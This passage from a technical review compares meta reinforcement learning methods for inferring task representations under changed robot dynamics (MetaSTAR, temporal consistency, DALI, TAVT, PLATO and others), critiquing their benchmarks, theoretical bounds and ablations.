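Guo and colleagues also removed w while keeping the relational head, and report that both parts improved returns and predictions. Pendulum was a partial exception, where the version without w had lower prediction errors during training but also lower returns, which they attribute to mild overfitting. They show the returns for this ablation only as curves, so it's hard to tell how much of RIA's gain comes from grouping by trajectory and how much from grouping by estimated effect.

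The main comparison also shows a mismatch between prediction error and return. On Half-Cheetah's test environments, TMCL's prediction error was 1.01 and CaDM's was 0.62, but TMCL's return was over 50% higher. A planner needs accurate predictions mainly for the actions it considers choosing, and an average over all predictions may not reflect accuracy on those actions. The difference in error could also be noise, because TMCL's error had a spread of 0.62.

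### MetaSTAR on changed dynamics

MetaSTAR provides a useful comparison because its paper tests both kinds of context. Qian and colleagues used 30 training tasks and 10 test tasks per family. For the hopper and walker, they multiplied body mass and ground friction by factors between about 0.3 and 3.4, a wider range than Jeong and colleagues used. Ant-Dir, where only the target direction changes, is included for comparison:

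| Method | Hopper, offline contexts | Hopper, agent's own | Walker, offline contexts | Walker, agent's own | Ant-Dir, offline contexts | Ant-Dir, agent's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 253 ± 35 | 245 ± 30 | 116 ± 31 | 84 ± 50 | 194 ± 42 | 115 ± 27 |
| CSRO | 236 ± 22 | 242 ± 31 | 28 ± 33 | 54 ± 34 | 141 ± 42 | 109 ± 33 |
| UNICORN | 296 ± 24 | 289 ± 22 | 103 ± 30 | 117 ± 86 | 210 ± 40 | 140 ± 36 |
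| MetaSTAR | 276 ± 24 | 279 ± 25 | 140 ± 24 | 139 ± 27 | 236 ± 48 | 230 ± 42 |

With offline contexts, CORRO scored 300 ± 29 on the hopper and 126 ± 25 on the walker. In a separate test, each agent collected its own context over five episodes. By the last episode, CORRO had the highest hopper return of all five methods, 302 ± 19 compared with MetaSTAR's 270 ± 12. MetaSTAR led on the walker, with 158 ± 6 compared with CORRO's 119 ± 13.

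MetaSTAR's large advantage on Ant-Dir doesn't carry over to the hopper, where two older methods did slightly better. CORRO also trained faster there, taking 9.6 hours compared with MetaSTAR's 21.7. MetaSTAR has the best mean on the walker in each test, but with three runs and spreads above 20, this is weak evidence that it performs better.

The walker returns are also low in absolute terms. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, and the robot earns 1 point per step for staying upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. A walker that stood still for the whole episode would earn almost 200. Every method in the table averaged less than that, so the robots must often have fallen early or moved backwards. Differences between agents that can't reliably stay upright are weak evidence of how well a good walking policy adapts to a new mass.

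Qian and colleagues tested the same robots but rewarded them only for speeds near 1.5. With its own contexts, MetaSTAR scored 89 ± 3 on the hopper and 82 ± 2 on the walker, while the best scores among FOCAL, CSRO and UNICORN were 84 ± 4 and 76 ± 2. These gains are small but more consistent than those with the usual reward.

These gains may not come from the representation. MetaSTAR also trains its policy on imagined transitions and lowers the estimated value of actions that the data don't support, while the baselines do neither in the same way. In the ablation, removing the world-model loss generally lowered returns. Without the lowered value estimates, returns also fell in many families but rose slightly on the ordinary hopper.

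Qian and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to credit the representation. They prove that if the loss for predicting the next compressed state is at most ε, the distributions of z under two behaviour policies differ by at most √(2ε) in total variation, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. But they clip the loss at 1 during training, so training does not push it lower. At ε = 1 the bound is 1.41, which is above the maximum possible difference and so rules nothing out. The proof also assumes that a low prediction loss makes z similar across all contexts from a task, which is close to what it is supposed to show. The average-force encoder's output could help with prediction and still change with the policy.

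### When the test context comes from the task's own expert

CausalCOMRL and CATAL take their test contexts from offline data, so the link between task and behaviour policy can persist from training to test. Cong and colleagues train a separate agent on every test task and keep 200 of its trajectories. Zhang and colleagues also use stored datasets.

The force encoder would pass such a test, as it did with the new cart of mass 1.5, so high returns with these contexts don't show that an encoder has stopped relying on the policy that collected the data.

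The setup is also an unrealistic model of deployment, because if a trained agent for the new environment already exists, one could use it instead of adapting another. Qian and colleagues make a related objection to testing with offline contexts, which they call "idealized but impractical" because it ignores context shift.

In the alternative, the agent starts every task with random actions, then switches to its learned policy while newer transitions replace the old ones. The random actions contain no information about the task, so the force encoder would fail at first. The learned policy's actions then depend on z, so a wrong first estimate of z could affect the later context.

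The source of the context mattered much less for changed dynamics than we would expect from this argument. Averaged over the four methods in the table, switching to the agent's own contexts lowered the return by 47 points on Ant-Dir but by less than 2 on the hopper, and raised it by about 2 on the walker. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested FOCAL with contexts from other tasks' policies.

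The returns of CausalCOMRL and CATAL on the hopper and walker might therefore change little with a better test, but neither paper includes one. The MetaSTAR data also come from whole training histories, which contain many overlapping actions. Data from a few experts could make the shortcut much more useful and the damage much greater.

A small drop can also mean that the policy hardly uses z. One cautious gait might work almost equally well for many masses, in which case even a poor task representation would do little harm. The three offline papers don't include a policy without z or a policy given the true mass and friction, so we don't know how much a perfect task representation could improve the returns.

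A task representation has more room to improve returns in RIA's experiments. A dynamics model without one scored 1,721 on Half-Cheetah, compared with RIA's 10,859. Guo and colleagues copied the lower score from Lee and colleagues' earlier paper, so implementation differences may contribute to the gap, but they are unlikely to explain one this large. RIA also builds z from the agent's own recent steps, so its returns don't depend on an expert's data from the test environment.

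### Tidy plots and high returns

All four papers use plots of z, usually made with t-SNE, as evidence. These plots can show that an encoder fails to distinguish tasks, but they are less useful for explaining returns.

MetaSTAR's hopper results illustrate this. Its plot shows compact, well-separated groups, and Qian and colleagues describe the other methods' groups as disordered and sometimes overlapping. But CORRO and UNICORN had slightly higher returns on the same benchmark. Similarly, TMCL had high returns despite poor clustering.

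One possible reason is that a policy can use differences that a two-dimensional plot distorts. The policy may also need only a rough estimate of mass, so separating every pair of tasks would not help. A model can also store information about the environment outside z, as TMCL does.

Qian and colleagues made some of their plots with contexts that the agent collected itself. Those plots are a better check on the influence of the original behaviour policies than CausalCOMRL's plots, which use replay-buffer data.

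Cong and colleagues plotted CATAL's z for masses of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 times the default and found three clear groups. This shows that z responds to mass. But the other factors were fixed, so a representation that mixes mass and friction would also give three groups.

### What carries over from one paper to another

None of the four papers compares CausalCOMRL, CATAL and RIA with one another. RIA addresses a different setting, with no task labels and with new data during training, so a direct comparison would require changing at least one method.

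The baselines do provide a partial check, because several teams ran the same methods. The table shows mean returns with offline contexts on new tasks from the training range:

| Method and robot | CausalCOMRL paper | CATAL paper | MetaSTAR paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL, hopper | 196.5 | 164.0 | 253 |
| CORRO, hopper | 250.8 | 261.8 | 300 |
| CSRO, hopper | not tested | 232.6 | 236 |
| FOCAL, walker | 318.6 | 225.8 | 116 |
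| CORRO, walker | 368.1 | 270.1 | 126 |
| CSRO, walker | not tested | 297.8 | 28 |

The same method can get very different returns on similarly named benchmarks. CORRO's walker return ranges from 126 to 368, a much larger difference than any causal component produced. The papers vary different physical parameters over different ranges, so one can't rank the two methods by comparing CausalCOMRL's 426.7 with CATAL's 318.3.

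The order of the methods within each paper is more informative. CORRO beat FOCAL in all six comparisons, which suggests that its advantage is real, though some of the gaps are small. CSRO beat FOCAL by about 70 points on each robot in the CATAL paper but lost to it on both robots in the MetaSTAR paper. CSRO adds its penalty to FOCAL's loss, so this comparison tests the penalty fairly directly. Whether removing information about the behaviour part helps seems to depend on the data and the implementation.

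Almost all of these results come from simulated walking, running and hopping in MuJoCo, where the hidden factors are a few constant multipliers and the agent observes joint positions and speeds without noise. Guo and colleagues also had patients in mind, but their experiments use only a pendulum and simulated robots. In patients, the hidden factors may change over time, affect which treatment a doctor chooses, and be undetectable until the patient takes a particular drug. Methods that infer a hopper's mass from ten steps have not yet been tested under these conditions.

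## Can better prediction or wider training data do the same without causal structure?

A spurious feature persists only as long as it helps with the training objective. A harder prediction target or more varied data might therefore make it useless, with no need for a causal graph, an independence penalty or a list of task factors. Several recent methods rely on this idea, and some achieve higher returns than methods designed to remove traces of the behaviour policy.

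### Predicting several steps ahead

In *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues train the task encoder to help predict the future in a compressed version of the state. An observation encoder turns each state into a latent vector x. A dynamics model D predicts the next vector from the current one, the action and z, then uses its own prediction as the starting point for the step after. A reward model R predicts the rewards along the way. In its simplest form, the loss is

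```
loss = Σ γʰ · ( ‖D(x̂ₕ, aₕ, z) − xₕ₊₁‖² + (R(x̂ₕ, aₕ, z) − rₕ)² ),   h = 0, …, H − 1
x̂ₕ₊₁ = D(x̂ₕ, aₕ, z)
```

The experiments use H = 5. The target vectors come from a slowly updated copy of the observation encoder. With the first term alone, the observation encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every state the same vector, but predicting rewards requires it to keep some information. The task encoder reads a random sample of transitions from the task's dataset, so it would gain little by copying an outcome into z the way the speed encoder did.

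Predicting several steps ahead raises the loss from small errors in z. Suppose the latent vector is the light cart's speed, each push has force 1, and the mass encoded in z is 1.1 instead of 1. The model then predicts a gain of 0.91 per step instead of 1. Its error grows from 0.09 after one step to 0.45 after five, because the errors accumulate. Ignoring the discount, the squared errors over the five steps total 11 times as much as those of five separate one-step predictions.

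A longer horizon doesn't make z task-relevant. With 80/20 pushes and a long context, five-step predictions based on the average force are still nearly as good as those based on the mass. With separate pushes, a model can predict perfectly over any horizon without using z.

### Does a low prediction loss guarantee a good z?

Nakhaei and colleagues support their method with a bound on the value error, the gap between the return that a policy would earn in the learned model and the return it would earn in the real task:

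```
value error ≤ εR / (1 − γ) + γ · Rmax · εP / (1 − γ)²
```

Rmax is the largest possible reward per step, εR is the error in predicted rewards and εP is the error in predicted transitions. Each error has three parts, which come from compressing the state, using an imperfect dynamics model and using z in place of the true task. The bound's main theoretical contribution is that it doesn't require the model to reconstruct the original state.

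The bound is very loose at the discount factor used in the experiments, γ = 0.99. The factor in front of εP is then 9,900 · Rmax, while the value error can never exceed 200 · Rmax. The bound is informative only if εP is below about 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 2. A deterministic model with continuous latent vectors has an εP of 2 if it misses the next vector by any amount, because two distributions on different points don't overlap. The main experiments use discrete codes and a classification loss, which avoids this particular problem.

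The errors in the bound are also worst cases over all states and actions, whereas training reduces an average over the dataset. For the carts with separate pushes, a model that always predicts a gain of 1 has zero training loss, but it is wrong about a heavy cart pushed with force 1, so its worst-case error is large. When Nakhaei and colleagues estimated the three parts on training transitions, the part due to z was usually the largest. This supports their focus on the task encoder, but the estimates don't cover errors under a new behaviour policy.

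Qian and colleagues make a stronger claim for MetaSTAR. The model compresses each state and the previous reward into a random latent vector e. A transformer, a network that can relate any step in a sequence to any earlier one, processes these vectors and the actions and produces a summary hₜ after each step. The model uses hₜ to predict the distribution of the next latent vector. An extra query at the end of the sequence gathers information from the whole history, and a separate output layer converts the result into z.

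Qian and colleagues reach their √(2ε) bound, mentioned earlier, in four steps:

1. Suppose the dynamics loss, the KL divergence between the actual and predicted distributions of the next latent vector, is at most ε.
2. Then the distribution of z given a context is, on average, within ε of one reference distribution for the task, whichever policy collected the context. They call this calibration.
3. So, within a task, z shares at most ε of information with the behaviour part.
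4. So the distributions of z under any two behaviour policies differ by at most √(2ε).

The third and fourth steps follow from the second by standard inequalities, but the second doesn't follow from the first, because z doesn't appear in the dynamics loss. Replacing the last layer of a trained MetaSTAR model with one that sets z to the average push would leave the predictions and the dynamics loss unchanged. Yet with the 80/20 pushes, the light cart's z would be close to 1.2 under its own expert and close to 1.8 under the heavy cart's expert, and with long contexts the two distributions would hardly overlap.

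Qian and colleagues describe calibration as a standard condition that holds when the model is well specified and trained far enough. They also allow an additional task-dependent constant, which can be any size, so the second step no longer limits how much z depends on the policy. Another of their theorems, which links the dynamics loss to the information z carries about outcomes, has a similar gap. The proof assumes that z retains all the relevant information in the hidden summaries, but the final layer could discard some of it.

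MetaSTAR applies only FOCAL's loss directly to z. Each task's dataset covers a whole training history, so this loss penalises a z that changes between early and late policies within the same task. The dynamics loss can help indirectly, because it shapes the transformer used to compute z. MetaSTAR may therefore learn a fairly stable z in practice, even though the theorem doesn't explain why.

### What prediction gained when the dynamics changed

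Nakhaei and colleagues tested their agents without expert data; each agent started with z at zero and updated it from its own transitions. The table compares their full method, which adds an InfoNCE loss, with the best of five baselines in each case. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals over six runs.

| What varies | Best baseline, inside the range | Temporal consistency, inside | Best baseline, outside | Temporal consistency, outside |
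|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper: mass | 536 ± 16 | 566 ± 14 | 551 ± 11 | 583 ± 4 |
| Walker: friction | 522 ± 22 | 578 ± 14 | 485 ± 25 | 474 ± 30 |
| Cheetah: torso length, target speed | 861 ± 25 | 935 ± 12 | 849 ± 24 | 866 ± 20 |
| Finger: link length, target speed | 931 ± 9 | 972 ± 5 | 846 ± 18 | 887 ± 12 |
| Walker: torso length, target speed | 900 ± 49 | 937 ± 10 | 706 ± 36 | 788 ± 28 |

The method had the highest mean in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was the walker's friction, where a lead of 56 points inside the training range disappeared outside it. Predicting further ahead does not by itself explain the gains. A baseline that predicted several steps ahead in the original state space scored 423 on unfamiliar hopper masses, well below FOCAL's 547.

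The task encoder may not be responsible for most of the improvement either. In this method, the policy reads the latent vector x instead of the raw state. Nakhaei and colleagues also trained a version in which the policy reads x but the task encoder uses only FOCAL's loss. In a test where the agent first collected three trajectories, the returns inside the training range were:

| Family with varying length and speed | FOCAL, raw state | FOCAL, latent state | Full method |
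|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 852 | 940 | 945 |
| Finger | 881 | 971 | 968 |
| Walker | 875 | 930 | 935 |

Changing the policy's input accounts for over 90% of the gain in all three families, and the choice of encoder loss made no clear difference in them outside the range. On families where only the goal varies, temporal consistency alone did much worse than the full method, scoring 488 on Ant-Dir compared with 863.

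A better z may also improve scores little on the hopper and the walker. DreamerV3, a general-purpose world model without a separate task encoder, scored 555 on the hopper with varying mass, compared with 580 for the full method. On tasks where a robot finger has to spin an object at different speeds in either direction, DreamerV3 scored 187, compared with 947 for the full method. Nakhaei and colleagues suggest that DreamerV3 does better when the best policies for different tasks are similar.

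On changed dynamics, MetaSTAR's returns were slightly behind two older methods on the hopper and ahead on the walker. Its tests outside the training range vary only the goal. On unfamiliar Ant-Dir headings, it scored 59 while the best of the four older methods scored 1, but this was still far below the 269 it scored on familiar headings.

*Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Röder, Benad and colleagues, 2025) adds a task encoder to DreamerV3. The method, DALI, learns from data it collects itself. The encoder reads a short window of observations and actions, and is trained so that its output helps predict the next observation. One version adds a second loss that aligns this output with the world model's latent state.

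DALI was tested on a task where the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup. The string length varied, and gravity was between 4.9 and 14.7 in training but as low as 0.98 or as high as 19.6 in the test. All methods scored above 0.9 inside the training range. Outside it, DALI scored 0.37, while DreamerV3 trained on the same range of environments scored about 0.20. With images instead of state variables, the scores were 0.27 and 0.14. On a walker with varying gravity and motor strength, DALI's lead was only 4%.

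DALI achieved this without giving each factor its own dimension. When Röder and colleagues changed the most influential of its eight dimensions, the imagined ball moved as if the string had become shorter and gravity stronger. They present this as evidence that DALI has learned consistent physics, but it also means that one dimension mixes two task factors. That mixture is reasonable for a swinging ball, because the frequency of small swings depends on the ratio of gravity to string length. The mixture may be all the agent needs for much of this task.

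### More tasks or more policies?

Running the same policies on every cart removes the shortcut, as explained earlier. Predicting the outcome of another transition then favours the ratio encoder, even without causal structure. Methods that collect their own data can come close to this setup. DALI's theory assumes it, because the guarantee that a short window reveals the task holds only if an exploratory policy produces distinguishable trajectories in different environments.

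Adding more tasks doesn't have the same effect. Suppose we train on a hundred carts, each with its own expert who always pushes with a force equal to the cart's mass. The force encoder identifies all hundred carts perfectly, and it gives the same output as the ratio encoder on every transition. No prediction target computed from those data can therefore separate the two encoders. Separating them requires data from different pushes on the same cart.

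A little variation in the pushes may not be enough to prevent guessing the cart from them. If each of the original two experts uses its usual push 60% of the time, guessing the cart from the more frequent push is wrong in 15% of contexts with 25 transitions. With 64 transitions, the number Nakhaei and colleagues use in training, the guess is wrong in only about 5%. Longer contexts make a small imbalance easier to detect, so the pushes must be closer to balanced.

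Task-aware virtual training (TAVT) tries to create the missing combinations. Kim and colleagues (not the team that tested a real four-legged robot) take weighted averages of the training tasks' representations. The weights add up to 1, but some can be negative, so a virtual task can lie outside the training range. For two carts whose z is their mass, TAVT's settings would allow virtual masses from 0.5 to 2.5. A decoder takes real states and actions and generates the rewards and next states that the virtual task would produce.

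One loss trains the encoder to recover the virtual task's z from this generated context. If TAVT took a push of 1 from the light cart's data and generated the outcome for a mass of 2, the force encoder would still output 1 and fail, while the ratio encoder would correctly output 2. Another loss trains the distances between representations to match the average difference between the tasks' rewards and next states at the same states and actions. These losses address the spurious feature more directly than temporal consistency does.

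They still depend on the decoder correctly predicting how a heavy cart responds to a push of 1. With separate pushes, the training data contains no example of this. The loss for recovering z trains the decoder as well as the encoder, so the two could settle on any invented outcome from which the encoder can recover z. TAVT also trains a discriminator to reject unrealistic contexts, but the discriminator has no real example of this combination to compare against. TAVT collects data online, where such gaps are less likely than in a fixed dataset from separate experts.

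When the dynamics vary, TAVT trains its value function on a mixture of 10% generated next state and 90% real next state from the original task, because larger generated shares made the value estimates too high. If the light cart gains 1 and the virtual cart should gain 0.5, the mixture gains 0.95. So while the encoder trains on new dynamics, the policy learns from transitions that are still close to the old ones.

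Kim and colleagues trained hoppers and walkers with body masses of up to 0.5 times the default, or between 3 and 3.5 times, and tested them between 0.75 and 2.75 times. They call the test tasks out-of-distribution, but the test masses lie between the two training ranges. TAVT had the highest final return on both robots. On the walker, it came close to a version that had also trained on the test masses. Removing the virtual tasks clearly lowered the walker's return, so the generated data helped. But the policy also trains on the virtual tasks, so we can't tell from this result how much of the gain came from a better encoder.

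### When the policy is the bottleneck

Even a perfect encoder gives the policy an unfamiliar input when the task is outside the training range. Jeong and colleagues argue that most work on task representations overlooks this. If the encoder correctly infers a mass of 2.5 but the policy has only received values between 1 and 2, nothing in training determines how the policy should act. They add that an encoder that packs the training tasks more tightly makes the problem worse.

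Röder and colleagues' experiments with DALI support their argument. They compared it with two agents that received the true gravity and string length. Outside the training range, these agents scored 0.23 and 0.28 on the ball task, compared with DALI's 0.37. Knowing the exact task factors was apparently less useful there than having a representation that the policy could extrapolate from. On the walker task with images, however, an agent given the true values did best.

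Jeong and colleagues' method, PLATO, keeps CSRO's encoder and changes how the policy trains. It pushes each training task's z away from the average of the current batch:

```
z_new = z + α · σ · (d / d̄)ᵖ · (unit vector pointing away from the average)
```

Here d is the distance of z from the average, d̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these distances, α sets the overall size of the push, and p is 2 by default. Suppose z is a cart's mass, α = 2, and the batch contains masses of 1, 1.2, 1.8 and 2. The average is 1.5, d̄ is 0.4 and σ is 0.1. The heaviest cart moves from 2 to 2.31, outside the training range, while the cart at 1.8 moves only to 1.91. Most of the training on unfamiliar values therefore starts from tasks near the edge of that range.

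Several dynamics models then predict a short trajectory at the new z, starting from a real state. The policy learns from each imagined step with weight

```
w = 1 / (1 + λ · u)
```

where u measures how much the models disagree and λ sets how cautious the training is. PLATO had a higher average return outside the training range than five baselines in all eight MuJoCo families, which include robots with changed mass and friction. Inside the range, it remained competitive.

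PLATO does not fix in the value function the problem it addresses in the policy. By default, the value function trains only on real transitions with familiar values of z, but the imagined steps use it to evaluate actions at unfamiliar values. The weight w detects disagreement about the next state and reward, not errors in these evaluations. Jeong and colleagues justify this default by proving that imagined data can bias the value function in proportion to the error of the dynamics models. MetaSTAR, by Qian and colleagues, trains the value function on both real and imagined data and relies on its lowered value estimates to limit the resulting bias.

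PLATO also assumes that unfamiliar tasks tend to lie further from the average than the training tasks do. This suits a test on heavier or lighter robots, but not TAVT's test, where the masses fall between two training bands. PLATO needs an encoder that already represents the task rather than the behaviour policy. If z encoded the average push, moving it further from the average would prepare the policy for a more forceful expert instead of a heavier cart.
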